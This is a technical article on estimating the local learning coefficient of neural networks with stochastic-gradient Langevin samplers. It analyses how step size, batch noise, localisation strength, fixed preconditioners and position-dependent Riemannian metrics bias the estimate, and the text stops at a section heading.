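# Preconditioned and Adaptive Stochastic-Gradient Langevin Samplers for Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient

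## The local learning coefficient and how Langevin sampling estimates it

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how degenerate a minimum of a neural network's loss is. Roughly, it counts the directions in which the weights cannot move without raising the loss, with directions in which the loss rises slowly counting only partly. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Researchers use λ as a measure of a trained network's complexity, and they track it over training to find when the network's behaviour changes.

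Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it by running a noisy version of gradient descent around the trained weights and recording how far the loss rises. The standard sampler for this is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses one step size for every parameter. Adaptive samplers give each parameter its own step size, or use momentum with friction that they adjust as they run. Judging whether they make the estimate more accurate or only steadier requires a precise definition of λ.

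### Loss, minima and volume

A network's D parameters, or weights, form a vector w. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network predicts with those weights, averaged over the data distribution. L_n(w) is the same average over the n available examples. Training moves w towards a minimum w₀, where no small change in w lowers the loss. The theory below applies only when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, which includes mean squared error and cross-entropy.

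At a non-degenerate minimum, the second derivative of the loss is positive in every direction, so the loss rises quadratically. At a degenerate minimum, the second derivative is zero in at least one direction. Along such a flat direction, the loss may rise as a fourth power, for example, or not at all. Neural networks have many flat directions, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several sources. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so one can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. If a unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. One can also insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two weight matrices that multiply each other without changing their product.

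To turn this into a number, take all the weights near w₀ whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by at most a tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of that region. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ through the way this volume shrinks as δ goes to zero:

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. When m = 1, the law is V(δ) ∝ δ^λ, so halving the tolerance δ divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying the weights to within half the error therefore takes about λ more bits.

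At a non-degenerate minimum, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose radii shrink like √δ, so in D dimensions its volume shrinks like δ^(D/2) and λ = D/2. The curvatures affect c but not the exponent, so all non-degenerate minima in D dimensions have the same λ. Degeneracy lowers λ. For two parameters, L = w₁² + w₂² gives λ = D/2 = 1, while L = w₁²w₂⁴ gives λ = 1/4.

Lau and colleagues also prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Using a fixed step size for each parameter is equivalent to rescaling the parameters, which is one such change. In principle, then, this kind of preconditioning does not alter the λ being estimated, but the practical estimator is not fully invariant.

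### A one-parameter example

For a single weight w with loss L(w) = w^(2k), where k is a positive whole number, the loss is at most δ when |w| is at most δ^(1/(2k)). This interval has length 2δ^(1/(2k)), so the exponent of δ is λ = 1/(2k). The ordinary parabola (k = 1) has λ = 1/2, and the flatter fourth power (k = 2) has λ = 1/4. At δ = 0.0001, the interval has length 0.02 for the parabola and 0.2 for the fourth power.

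Reading λ off in this way means measuring a volume, which is hopeless in a million dimensions. Sampling gets at the same exponent by another route. Draw w at random with probability density proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where β is a positive number whose role comes later, and look at the quantity s = nβ·w^(2k). Since |w| is proportional to s^(1/2k), the change of variables from w to s brings in a factor s^(1/2k − 1), and the density of s is proportional to

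s^(1/2k − 1) · exp(−s)

This is a gamma distribution with shape 1/(2k) and scale 1, so the average of nβL equals the shape, 1/(2k), which is exactly λ. This average does not depend on nβ, because raising nβ concentrates the draws nearer the minimum and lowers their average loss by the same factor.

If the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, their contributions add. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains that a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction that the data do not constrain adds 0. For a product, only the smallest contribution counts, so w₁²w₂⁴ gives 1/4, not 3/4.

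### The estimator and its inverse temperature

The example suggests the estimator that Lau and colleagues use for real networks. It averages the loss over weights sampled near w₀, subtracts the loss at w₀ and multiplies the difference by nβ.

estimated λ = nβ × (average of L_n over the sampled weights − L_n(w₀))

The inverse temperature β, usually set to 1/log n, reduces how strongly the data constrain the sampled weights. With a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,400, so a mean excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. An error of 0.001 in the baseline L_n(w₀) shifts the estimate by the same amount. Lau and colleagues compute the baseline over the full dataset, while Hitchcock and Hoogland compute it from the first small batch, which takes less compute but is noisier.

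The justification comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012), which sets β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. It proves that, for large n, the average of nL_n over the sampled weights is the sum of four terms: nL_n at the best possible weights, λ/β, a random term of typical size √(λ/2β), and a remainder that stays bounded. The λ/β term comes from the same gamma-function step as in the one-parameter example. The proof first uses a theorem from algebraic geometry to rewrite the loss near any degenerate minimum as a product of even powers.

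The proof requires β to go to zero while nβ grows, and β ~ 1/log n satisfies both conditions. The loss on n examples differs from the true loss by random fluctuations, which enter the sampled average with a factor √β, so they fade as β goes to zero. As nβ grows, the draws concentrate near the minimum. The constant β₀ = 1 comes from Watanabe's approximation of the Bayes free energy, a score for comparing statistical models. He showed that the temperature at which the approximation is exact approaches 1/log n. Other constants work equally well for estimating λ in the limit, and some practitioners simply tune the product nβ.

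The estimate converges slowly. Subtracting the baseline and multiplying by β leaves λ plus a random error of typical size at most √(λβ/2), when the model can represent the true distribution. With a million examples, this bound is about 1.9 (2%) for λ = 100 and 0.19 (19%) for λ = 1. Watanabe also warned against substituting the loss at the fitted weights for the loss at the best possible weights, because the gap between them can be much larger than D/2 in degenerate models. The LLC estimate multiplies this gap by β, so its effect shrinks only as fast as 1/log n. Lau and colleagues tested the substitution in deep linear networks, where λ is known, and saw no adverse effect.

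### Keeping the draws local

Watanabe's theorem concerns weights confined to a compact region, that is, a bounded one that includes its boundary. In the local version the region must also have w₀ as a lowest point and contain no equally good point more degenerate than w₀. Nobody knows how to find the edges of such a region in a real network. Lau and colleagues therefore replace the hard wall with a soft pull and sample from the localised tempered posterior:

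p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²)

The second term is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with localisation strength γ. Without this term, the density would have an infinite integral along any direction in which the loss is constant.

But a Gaussian has no boundary, so the theorem no longer applies as stated. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge this for their own experiments. Lau and colleagues show that the sampled average still has a leading term in log n, and they conjecture that its coefficient equals λ under suitable conditions on γ.

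The effect of γ is easy to see when the loss is quadratic. Let μ be the curvature in one direction, so that the loss there is μw²/2. From a formula that Ji and colleagues give, that direction contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A steep direction contributes almost exactly 1/2 and a perfectly flat one contributes 0, as they should. A direction with nβμ = γ contributes 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2, the same as a fourth-power direction would. With γ = 1 and a million examples, this happens at a curvature of about 0.000014. The estimate is thus a count of directions steeper than a threshold that the user sets through γ, and it approaches λ only as the threshold drops. Rescaling the weights changes the curvatures but not γ, so the estimate is not invariant to rescaling as λ is.

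*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for a single trained model, and recommends holding the sampler's settings fixed in any comparison. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, since a very strong pull overwhelms the gradient of the loss. Ji and colleagues could not find a pull of suitable strength for Pythia-1B, a public language model with 16 layers. Under standard localisation, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected the Gaussian and almost nothing of the data.

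### One step of SGLD

Classical samplers compute the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset at every step. SGLD uses a small random batch, which makes it the simplest member of the family called stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SGMCMC). The chain starts at w₀, and each step computes

w_new = w − (ε/2)·nβ·g − (ε/2)·γ·(w − w₀) + √ε·η

- The number ε is the step size. It sets the scale of all three changes to w.
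- The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the current batch. The factor nβ makes it an estimate of the gradient of nβL_n, and subtracting it moves the weights downhill.
- The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w₀, harder the further they have strayed.
- The vector η holds a fresh standard Gaussian number for every parameter. This noise keeps the chain from settling at the minimum.

The noise has variance ε and the downhill move has size proportional to ε. This matched scaling makes the chain sample the intended distribution when ε is small. Noise of the wrong size would make it sample at the wrong temperature, and with no noise the procedure would be ordinary training with a pull back toward the starting point.

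Computing gradients on batches adds noise beyond what the sampler injects deliberately. If one parameter's gradient has variance σ² across examples and the batch holds m examples, the variance of the batch noise is ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m) times that of the injected noise. Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, m = 500 and n = 10⁶ for networks of about 100 million parameters. These settings give a ratio of about 0.05σ², which is small when σ is 1 or less but reaches about 5 when σ = 10. The ratio is proportional to the step size ε, so smaller steps reduce it.

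Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that this noise removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. They tested its effect on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses the full gradient and rejects a proposed step when its numerical error is too large. The two methods gave closely matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. This suggests that batch noise does little harm in a small network at the one step size they tried.

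### Burn-in and the loss trace

Each step already computes the loss on its batch, and users record these values as the loss trace. Since the chain starts at a minimum, the trace should climb at first and then level off as the weights spread out to the region where the target distribution has its mass. Users discard the climb, called the burn-in, because including it in the average would pull the estimate down. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of each chain, as do Hitchcock and Hoogland, who discard 45,000 of 50,000 steps.

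*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which samples from the same kind of distribution for a related purpose, rejects a setting if the trace has large spikes, never levels off, or stays strongly autocorrelated, or if independent chains settle at different levels. It sweeps ε, nβ and γ over several training checkpoints until one setting avoids these problems at all of them. Lau and colleagues add that the plateau must be flat, because a slow upward slope can hide a serious underestimate.

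To check the step size, they also recommend computing the acceptance probability that the Metropolis-adjusted algorithm would assign to each step, without rejecting any steps. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average indicates numerical error, in which case the step should be smaller (the paper's sentence on this mistakenly reverses the two directions).

All these checks examine the chain. None of them tests whether the plateau sits at the right height.

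### How an estimate goes wrong

If the step size is too large, the sampler overshoots in the steepest directions, the loss rises above its proper level, and the estimate comes out too high. At still larger step sizes, the chain diverges and gives no estimate. All parameters share one step size, so the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others.

**Chain too short.** The steepest directions limit ε, so the chain moves slowly in the others. In the 100-million-parameter runs of Lau and colleagues, 50,000 steps of noise at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ move a weight about 0.03 from its start in a wholly flat direction, whereas the Gaussian with γ = 1 would allow a spread of 1. The spread of the draws in such directions depends on the length of the chain and hardly at all on γ. Wholly flat directions add nothing to λ, but gently sloping directions count for less than they should, which makes the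 estimate too low. With very small steps, the chain barely leaves w₀ and the estimate is near zero.

Batch noise and any finite step size make a chain sample the wrong distribution, even if it runs stably and levels off. The estimate is also distorted when w₀ is not a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) includes a calculation in which the loss is linear around w₀ with gradient v, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖v‖²/γ. This value is negative and reflects the slope and the tether, not curvature. An estimator that Imai proposed in 2019 drops the baseline and uses the variance of nβL, which also equals 1/(2k) in the one-parameter example. Batch noise inflates that variance, so Cai evaluates the loss several times at the same weights, estimates the noise from the spread and subtracts it. At one checkpoint of a small image classifier, the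 noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

Adaptive samplers address the conflict between large and small steps by adjusting the step size to the gradient. RMSPropSGLD, for example, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so it takes smaller steps where gradients are large and larger steps where they are small. This should let it tolerate a wider range of ε and move faster along flat directions, but it may also make it sample from the wrong distribution. Once step sizes depend on where the chain is, matching the noise to the drift, as in the update above, is no longer enough to keep the distribution correct. A sampler that ignores this can produce a loss trace that is flat and has little noise but sits at the wrong level.

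## How a fixed preconditioner changes step size, mixing and bias on a quadratic loss

The simplest preconditioner gives each parameter its own step size, fixed at the start. Because these step sizes do not depend on where the chain is, they do not change the target distribution, and any difference from plain SGLD comes from the rescaling. A quadratic loss is good for studying that difference because one can calculate the chain's spread at every step.

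Put the trained weights at zero and let the loss be

L_n(w) = ½ Σ a_i w_i²

where a_i is the curvature along weight i. The localised tempered posterior is then a Gaussian in which weight i has variance 1/h_i, with

h_i = nβa_i + γ

The number h_i is the stiffness of that direction: the pull of the data plus the pull of the Gaussian.

The calculation assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic, that its steep and flat directions line up with individual weights, and that the chain starts at the minimum. It also assumes that each batch gradient equals the true gradient plus an independent error of variance c_i/m, where c_i is the variance of the gradient across single examples and m is the batch size. The least realistic assumption is that this variance is the same wherever the chain is. For linear regression, *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines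 and Durmus, 2018) splits the error into a part that does not depend on the weights and a part that grows with distance from the minimum. The calculation here keeps only the first part.

### One direction, step by step

Since the directions do not interact, one can follow a single weight and drop the index. With ξ for the batch error and η for the injected noise, the SGLD update becomes

w_new = (1 − εh/2)·w − (ε/2)·nβ·ξ + √ε·η

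Each step shrinks the weight's deviation by a fixed factor and then adds two independent random terms. Their variances add, so the variance v of the weight follows

v_new = (1 − εh/2)²·v + ε + ε²(nβ)²c/(4m)

The chain settles when v_new equals v. Solving for v gives

v = (1/h) × (1 + ε(nβ)²c/(4m)) / (1 − εh/4)

The correct variance is 1/h, so the rest of the expression is error. Batch noise produces the numerator and the finite step size produces the denominator, and both make the variance too large.

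If εh reaches 4, the shrinking factor is −1, so apart from the noise, each step moves the chain as far past the minimum as it was before, and the chain no longer settles. Below that limit, a chain that starts at the minimum has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − εh/2)^(2t) of its final variance after t steps, which is close to 1 − exp(−εht) for small εh. The chain's speed, stability and accuracy therefore all depend on εh.

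The LLC estimate adds up nβ·a·v/2 over the directions. After t steps, one direction contributes

½ × nβa/(nβa + γ) × (1 + ε(nβ)²c/(4m)) / (1 − εh/4) × (1 − exp(−εht))

The true contribution is ½, so every other factor introduces bias. The γ factor and the last factor, which accounts for chain length, lower the estimate, and the fraction containing ε raises it.

### How much curvature one step size can serve

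Evaluating this formula requires c, the gradient variance. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a model that can represent the data, c equals a at the minimum, because the Fisher information is both the average squared gradient and the curvature. Setting c = a makes the batch-noise term approximately εh·nβ/(4m), as long as γ is small compared with nβa.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran their benchmark with a million examples, the usual β and batches of 500, which gives a batch-noise term of about 36·εh. The finite-step error is about εh/4, so the batch-noise error is roughly 145 times as large. The estimate in one direction is at most 10% too high if εh is below about 0.0027. A direction reaches 90% of its final variance within their 45,000 burn-in steps if εh is at least about 0.00005.

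These limits differ by a factor of about 54, so a single step size can keep the error within 10% only across directions whose stiffness differs by no more than that factor. Outside this range, the chain may still seem to be sampling correctly. At εh = 0.1, for example, the step size is 40 times below the stability limit, but the chain's variance levels off 4.7 times too large.

The table uses γ = 1 and ε = 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, which puts a direction with curvature 1 at the upper limit. The correct contribution is 0.5 in every row.

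| Curvature a | εh | Settled variance ÷ correct variance | Share reached after 45,000 steps | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 11.7 | 100% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 2.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 1.10 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.00027 | 1.01 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.000027 | 1.00 | 71% | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000028 | 1.00 | 12% | 0.06 |

Errors in different directions can cancel. A model with one direction of curvature 10 and one of curvature 0.001 would get an estimate of 1.06 when the true value is 1, although the sampler handles neither direction properly. Some step size always gives the right total on a quadratic, because the estimate is near zero when ε is tiny, grows without limit as ε approaches the stability limit, and changes smoothly in between. Matching a known λ at one step size is therefore weak evidence that a sampler works, and matching it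 over a wide range is much better evidence.

At this step size, the chain equilibrates only in directions with h above about 1,350. It would need roughly a thousand times as many steps for γ = 1, rather than the chain's length, to determine which directions count.

For batch sizes in this regime the window has a simple form:

range of stiffness ≈ 0.17 × (batch size × burn-in steps) / nβ

The range therefore depends on the number of examples the chain processes. The benchmark's burn-in processes 22.5 million examples, or 22.5 passes through the data. Doubling either the batch size or the chain length roughly doubles the range, until batch noise is so small that finite-step error dominates. More data with the same batch size and chain length narrows the range. Brosse and colleagues prove a related result for Bayesian linear regression with one parameter. If the batch size stays fixed and the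 step size shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, the distribution that SGLD samples does not approach the posterior as n grows.

Lau and colleagues had the same problem when they tuned SGLD for linear networks. They used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for networks of about a thousand parameters, but needed 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for networks of 100 million. Because the step size fell by a factor of 25 while the number of steps rose only by a factor of 5, a direction in the larger networks had to be about five times as stiff to equilibrate during the run.

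### How far the number depends on c = a

The factor of 54 depends on the label noise. The benchmark's loss is the plain squared error, without the multiplier 1/(2σ²) that would make it a log-likelihood for label noise of variance σ². This omission does not change λ, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change the exponent of its volume. But it changes the relation between gradient noise and curvature to c = 2σ²a, so the two are equal only when σ² = ½. The factor of 54 becomes about 27 for σ² = 1, about 2,000 for σ² = 0.01, and about 7,100 with no batch noise.

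Lau and colleagues generated the labels for their linear networks without noise, so every single-example gradient is zero at the true weights. The constant part of the batch error vanishes there, leaving only the part that grows with distance from those weights. Sampling with SGLD may therefore have been easier than it would be for a network trained on noisy labels, which would make their good results with a single step size for each group of models less surprising.

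One can also remove the constant part on purpose. Brosse and colleagues analyse a variant of SGLD that computes each batch's gradient at both the current weights and the minimum, then subtracts one from the other to cancel the error they share. Finding a minimum normally takes extra computation, but LLC estimation already starts at one. On the quadratic, the variant would widen the range from 54 to about 7,100 with twice the gradient computations. It is less clear how well it would work in a deep network, because the two gradients become less alike as the chain moves away from the minimum. None of the five samplers in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses this correction.

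### Separate step sizes as a change of coordinates

A fixed preconditioner G multiplies both the drift and the variance of the injected noise. For weight i the update is

w_new = w − (εG_i/2)·(nβ·g + γ·w) + √(εG_i)·η

This is the SGLD update with εG_i in place of ε. Every formula above holds with the same replacement, so the correct variance is still 1/h_i. The preconditioner changes only the errors and the mixing speed.

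If G_i = 1/h_i, the product εG_ih_i equals ε in every direction, so steep and flat directions mix at the same speed and have the same relative error. In the benchmark's settings, ε = 0.0002 would bring each direction to 99.99% of its final variance during burn-in, with a bias of about 0.7%. With ε in the middle of the window, G_i can be too large or too small by a factor of about 7 before the error passes 10%.

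The same update is plain SGLD in other coordinates. Define u_i = w_i/√G_i. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u_i is √G_i times the gradient with respect to w_i, and dividing the whole update by √G_i gives

u_new = u − (ε/2)·(gradient with respect to u) + √ε·η

Marceau-Caron and Ollivier (2017), in *Natural Langevin Dynamics for Neural Networks*, state this equivalence for any fixed positive-definite matrix, not only for one factor per parameter. When G_i = 1/h_i, all the stiffnesses are equal in the new coordinates, so the low-loss region is round and one step size suits every direction. The change of coordinates does not change λ.

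In *Fast Sampling and Inference via Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics*, Bhattacharya and Jiang (2023) note that the correction term Γ is zero when G is constant, so the continuous-time process has exactly the right stationary distribution. The discrete chain is only approximately correct, because it converges to a distribution that depends on the step size. They prove this for targets that curve upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount and whose gradient grows at most linearly. The quadratic target here satisfies both conditions, with γ supplying the curvature in the flat directions. A loss that rises as a fourth power violates the second.

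G has to multiply both the localising pull and the data's gradient. Running plain SGLD on u with an ordinary Gaussian pull in u pulls weight i with strength γ/G_i instead, so it samples a different distribution and can give a different estimate for a finite dataset.

A preconditioner with one factor per parameter can only rescale the space along the coordinate axes. For example, the loss for two weights might have curvature 100 along the direction in which both increase by equal amounts, and curvature 1 along the direction in which one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. The curvature along each weight's own axis is then 50.5, so a diagonal G based on these values scales both weights equally and leaves the factor of 100 between the two directions unchanged.

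A full matrix preconditioner would handle this case. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier recommend the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for c = a is the ideal preconditioner of the quadratic apart from γ. But that matrix has D × D entries, too many for a large network, so they keep only the diagonal and the terms that link each neuron's bias to its incoming weights. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units and averaging the predictions of many sampled networks. The test loss was 0.059 with the extra terms, 0.066 with the diagonal alone, 0.074 with RMSProp and 0.073 with plain SGLD. These losses measure prediction, and a sampler can predict well without getting volumes right.

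All of this assumes the curvatures are known. RMSPropSGLD instead estimates its preconditioning factors from recent gradients, and corrects only part of the spread in curvature.

### The ReLU-rescaling test

Lau and colleagues tested a fixed preconditioner in a case where they knew the right factors in advance. They used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, dividing the weights and biases of one layer by a number α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α. The outputs stay the same, but the first layer's curvatures grow by a factor of α² and the second's shrink by the same factor. Earlier work had used this symmetry to undermine measures of flatness based on second derivatives, because it can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. The rescaling does not change λ, and the experiment checked whether it changes the LLC estimate.

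Plain SGLD is impractical here. If the two layers start with equal curvature, rescaling by α makes their curvatures differ by a factor of α⁴, which uses up the whole range of 54 at α ≈ 2.7. At α = 10, the step size must be 100 times smaller to keep the first layer accurate, and the second layer's curvature is also 100 times smaller, so the second layer needs 10,000 times as many steps as before. Lau and colleagues varied α over eight orders of magnitude and report that the original sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps.

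They therefore multiplied the drift by a diagonal matrix A, set by hand from the known α, and computed the loss on the full dataset instead of on batches. The estimated LLC stayed constant, within statistical error, over the whole range of α and for several network sizes.

The printed matrix A has entries α² for the first layer and 1/α² for the second. But in the paper's text the first layer is divided by α, and compensating for this requires 1/α² for the first layer and α² for the second. The printed entries would fit a network whose first layer is multiplied by α, so this is probably a mix-up of conventions.

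The more serious problem is that the printed update multiplies the drift by A but leaves the injected noise at variance ε. On the quadratic, with small steps and little batch noise, the variance then settles at 1/(A_ih_i) instead of 1/h_i, so each direction contributes 1/(2A_i) to the estimate instead of ½. With the factors that compensate for α = 10, the first layer would count 100 times too much and the second 100 times too little. Swapping the two factors would not help, because the total would still change by orders of magnitude with α. The flat result that Lau and colleagues report is therefore hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Most likely their code rescaled the noise by √A and the formula omits this, but a reader who implements the update as printed will sample the wrong distribution.

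Even with the noise rescaled, the localising pull still breaks the invariance. In the layer that α stretches, the data's pull on a weight falls to nβa/α², while γ stays the same. With a million examples, a = 1 and γ = 1, the two are equal at α ≈ 270, and the layer's contribution to the estimate shrinks toward zero as α grows further. A range of eight orders of magnitude must include some α of at least 10,000 or at most 1/10,000. At that α, γ would have to be below about 0.00007 for the affected layer to lose less than a tenth of its contribution. The description of the experiment gives no value of γ, so the curve may be flat because the pull was very weak, or because Lau and colleagues rescaled it along with the weights.

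Other Bayesian methods that put an equal Gaussian on every weight have the same problem. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai show that a standard way of fitting such a Gaussian gives different answers for ReLU networks that compute the same function. They fix this by choosing one standard representative among all the rescaled versions of a network, fitting the Gaussian there and mapping it back to the original weights. A similar method would make the LLC estimate invariant to ReLU rescaling. A preconditioner alone cannot do this because it does not change the target distribution, including γ.

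The experiment confirms that a sampler with the right fixed factors can handle differences in scale that would stop plain SGLD, but it provides little information about how to find those factors. In a trained network, the differences in curvature do not come from a known α, and Lau and colleagues write that a practical version would have to learn its matrix while sampling. The factors would then change as the chain moves, so the change-of-coordinates argument would no longer apply.

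## Riemannian Langevin samplers, whose step sizes depend on position

A fixed preconditioner works only if someone knows the curvatures beforehand. Riemannian Langevin samplers compute the preconditioner from the model at each point the chain visits. *Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods* (Girolami and Calderhead, 2011) proposed them for target distributions with many strongly correlated parameters, where ordinary samplers need computationally intensive pilot runs for tuning.

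These samplers measure the length of a step with a Riemannian metric, which assigns a positive-definite matrix M(w) to each point w. A small move Δ from w has length √(ΔᵀM(w)Δ). M is usually the Fisher information matrix, so this length measures how much the move changes the model's predictions. Steps of equal length are therefore smaller in weights that affect the predictions more. To take such steps, the sampler uses the inverse G(w) = M(w)⁻¹ as its preconditioner. Most papers in this field write G for the metric, so their G⁻¹ is the G used here.

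In the ReLU-rescaling test, the Fisher matrix would grow or shrink with the curvatures, so nobody would need to set the factors by hand. However, a metric that suits the model does not necessarily improve sampling. Barthelmé, Beffy and colleagues (2010), in *Discussions on "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"*, called the construction "a beautiful mathematical device" but objected that its benefit for sampling was not immediately apparent.

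### The update and its correction term

Girolami and Calderhead used the full gradient and an accept-reject step. In 2013 Patterson and Teh, in *Stochastic Gradient Riemannian Langevin Dynamics on the Probability Simplex*, replaced the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and dropped the accept-reject step. For a target density π, such as the localised tempered posterior, the update is

w_new = w + (ε/2)·(G(w)·∇log π(w) + Γ(w)) + √ε·G(w)^½·η

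The noise has covariance εG(w), and the correction term is

Γ_i = Σ_j ∂G_ij/∂w_j

It vanishes when G is constant, which is why a fixed preconditioner does not need it.

A single weight shows what Γ does. Let p be the density of the chain, let a prime mark a derivative with respect to w, and take steps small enough to treat time as continuous. Without Γ, the drift carries probability past each point at the rate ½G·(log π)′·p. The noise carries it at the rate −½(Gp)′, away from places where Gp is high. The chain settles when the two flows cancel, which requires

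(Gp)′/(Gp) = (log π)′

So Gp is proportional to π, and the chain converges to a density proportional to π/G instead of π. It spends too much time where its steps are small, because it leaves those places slowly. With Γ = G′ in the drift, the terms containing G′ cancel, so p′/p = (log π)′ and p = π.

Smaller steps do not remove this error. Bhattacharya and Jiang analyse the chain without Γ in any number of dimensions and prove that it converges to a distribution that depends on the step size and is not the target. They assume upward curvature, as they do for a fixed G, and also that the preconditioner varies little with position.

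*A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Ma, Chen and Fox, 2015) gives a general form for these samplers, defined by two matrices. The first sets the noise, and the second, which is antisymmetric, circulates probability without adding noise. For any choice of the two, the paper gives the drift that keeps the target distribution stationary, including a correction term built from the derivatives of both matrices. The Riemannian sampler has G as its first matrix and zero as its second, while momentum samplers have a nonzero second matrix. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, every continuous Markov process with the right stationary distribution has this form, so a sampler that cannot be written this way does not have the target as its stationary distribution. One such sampler combines momentum with a position-dependent preconditioner but omits the correction term. It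 failed to converge to the target on two one-dimensional distributions, one with a single peak and one with two, while the corrected version converged on both.

Anyone who implements Γ from these papers should check the formula. Ma and colleagues point out that the term in earlier work, including Girolami and Calderhead's, applies to a density defined with respect to a different volume measure. Patterson and Teh printed the older term, though it equals Γ for the metric they used. Ma and colleagues add Γ in their theorem but subtract it in their discrete updates. In one dimension, a chain that subtracts Γ converges to a density proportional to π/G², which is worse than leaving the term out.

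### Degenerate minima and damping

When the model can represent the data, the Fisher matrix at a minimum equals the matrix of second derivatives, so it has no inverse at a degenerate minimum. The preconditioner would make steps infinitely long in exactly the directions that make λ smaller than D/2.

Patterson and Teh dealt with a mildly singular Fisher matrix. They sampled from a probability simplex, the set of K non-negative numbers that sum to one, and represented each point by K positive numbers θ divided by their total. Multiplying every θ by the same factor doesn't change the point, so the Fisher matrix has rank K − 1. They replaced it with the Fisher matrix of a closely related model in which the number of observations is also random, which gave the diagonal metric 1/θ and the preconditioner G = θ. In a test with ten categories, seven of them without observations, this sampler had a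 larger effective sample size than ordinary Langevin sampling in two other coordinate systems, with every sampler at its best step size. It had an accept-reject step, so the comparison measures mixing, not bias.

The substitution worked because Patterson and Teh knew the redundant direction exactly. A neural network has many flat directions that nobody has listed. The general remedy is damping, which adds a small constant τ to the diagonal before inverting. A direction with Fisher information f then gets the factor

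G = 1/(f + τ)

Where f is much larger than τ, the step adapts to the curvature. Where f is much smaller, the factor is 1/τ however flat the direction is, and the sampler behaves like plain SGLD with step size ε/τ. Reducing the damping τ therefore lengthens the steps along flat directions.

On the quadratic loss of the previous section, the ideal τ is γ/(nβ). This makes G proportional to 1/h in every direction, so even a completely flat direction equilibrates as fast as a steep one. With γ = 1 and a million examples, this τ is about 0.000014. The draws would then spread as far as γ allows in every flat direction. This faster mixing also has a drawback, because plain SGLD's slowness along flat directions keeps the draws close to the trained weights, whereas a sampler that mixes well relies entirely on γ for that. Ji and colleagues could not get γ right for Pythia-1B.

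A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so Γ is zero. That changes when the loss rises as a fourth power. Suppose a model has one weight and predicts w², the true value is zero, and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance ½. The excess loss is w⁴, so λ = 1/4, and the Fisher information is 8w². A damped Fisher sampler without Γ settles on

(8w² + τ) · exp(−nβw⁴)

Adding the factor w² to the calculation that gave λ = 1/(2k) raises the shape parameter of the gamma distribution from 1/4 to 3/4, so the estimate lies between these values, depending on τ. The table assumes small steps, a million examples and γ = 1. Its last column compares a completely flat direction with one whose curvature is far above τ.

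| Damping τ | Estimate without Γ (true value 0.25) | Steps needed in a flat direction ÷ steps needed in a steep one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.745 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 720 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 72,000 |

With the damping that gives good mixing, this direction counts three times as much as it should. Damping that removes this bias also removes nearly all the benefit. The error would not be visible in the loss trace. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier used τ = 0.0001, but they averaged their matrix over the whole trajectory, which makes it depend less on the current position.

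Including Γ gives 0.25 for every τ in the limit of small steps, but the steps have to be very small. The largest value of Γ here is about 1.8/τ^1.5, or 1.8 million at τ = 0.0001. With ε = 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, which lets steep directions equilibrate well within the benchmark's burn-in, Γ at its largest moves the weight about 0.0025 towards the minimum in one step, but the minimum is only 0.0020 away. The chain overshoots, and the discrete sampler no longer follows the process for which Γ is correct.

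### Affordable metrics that are not diagonal

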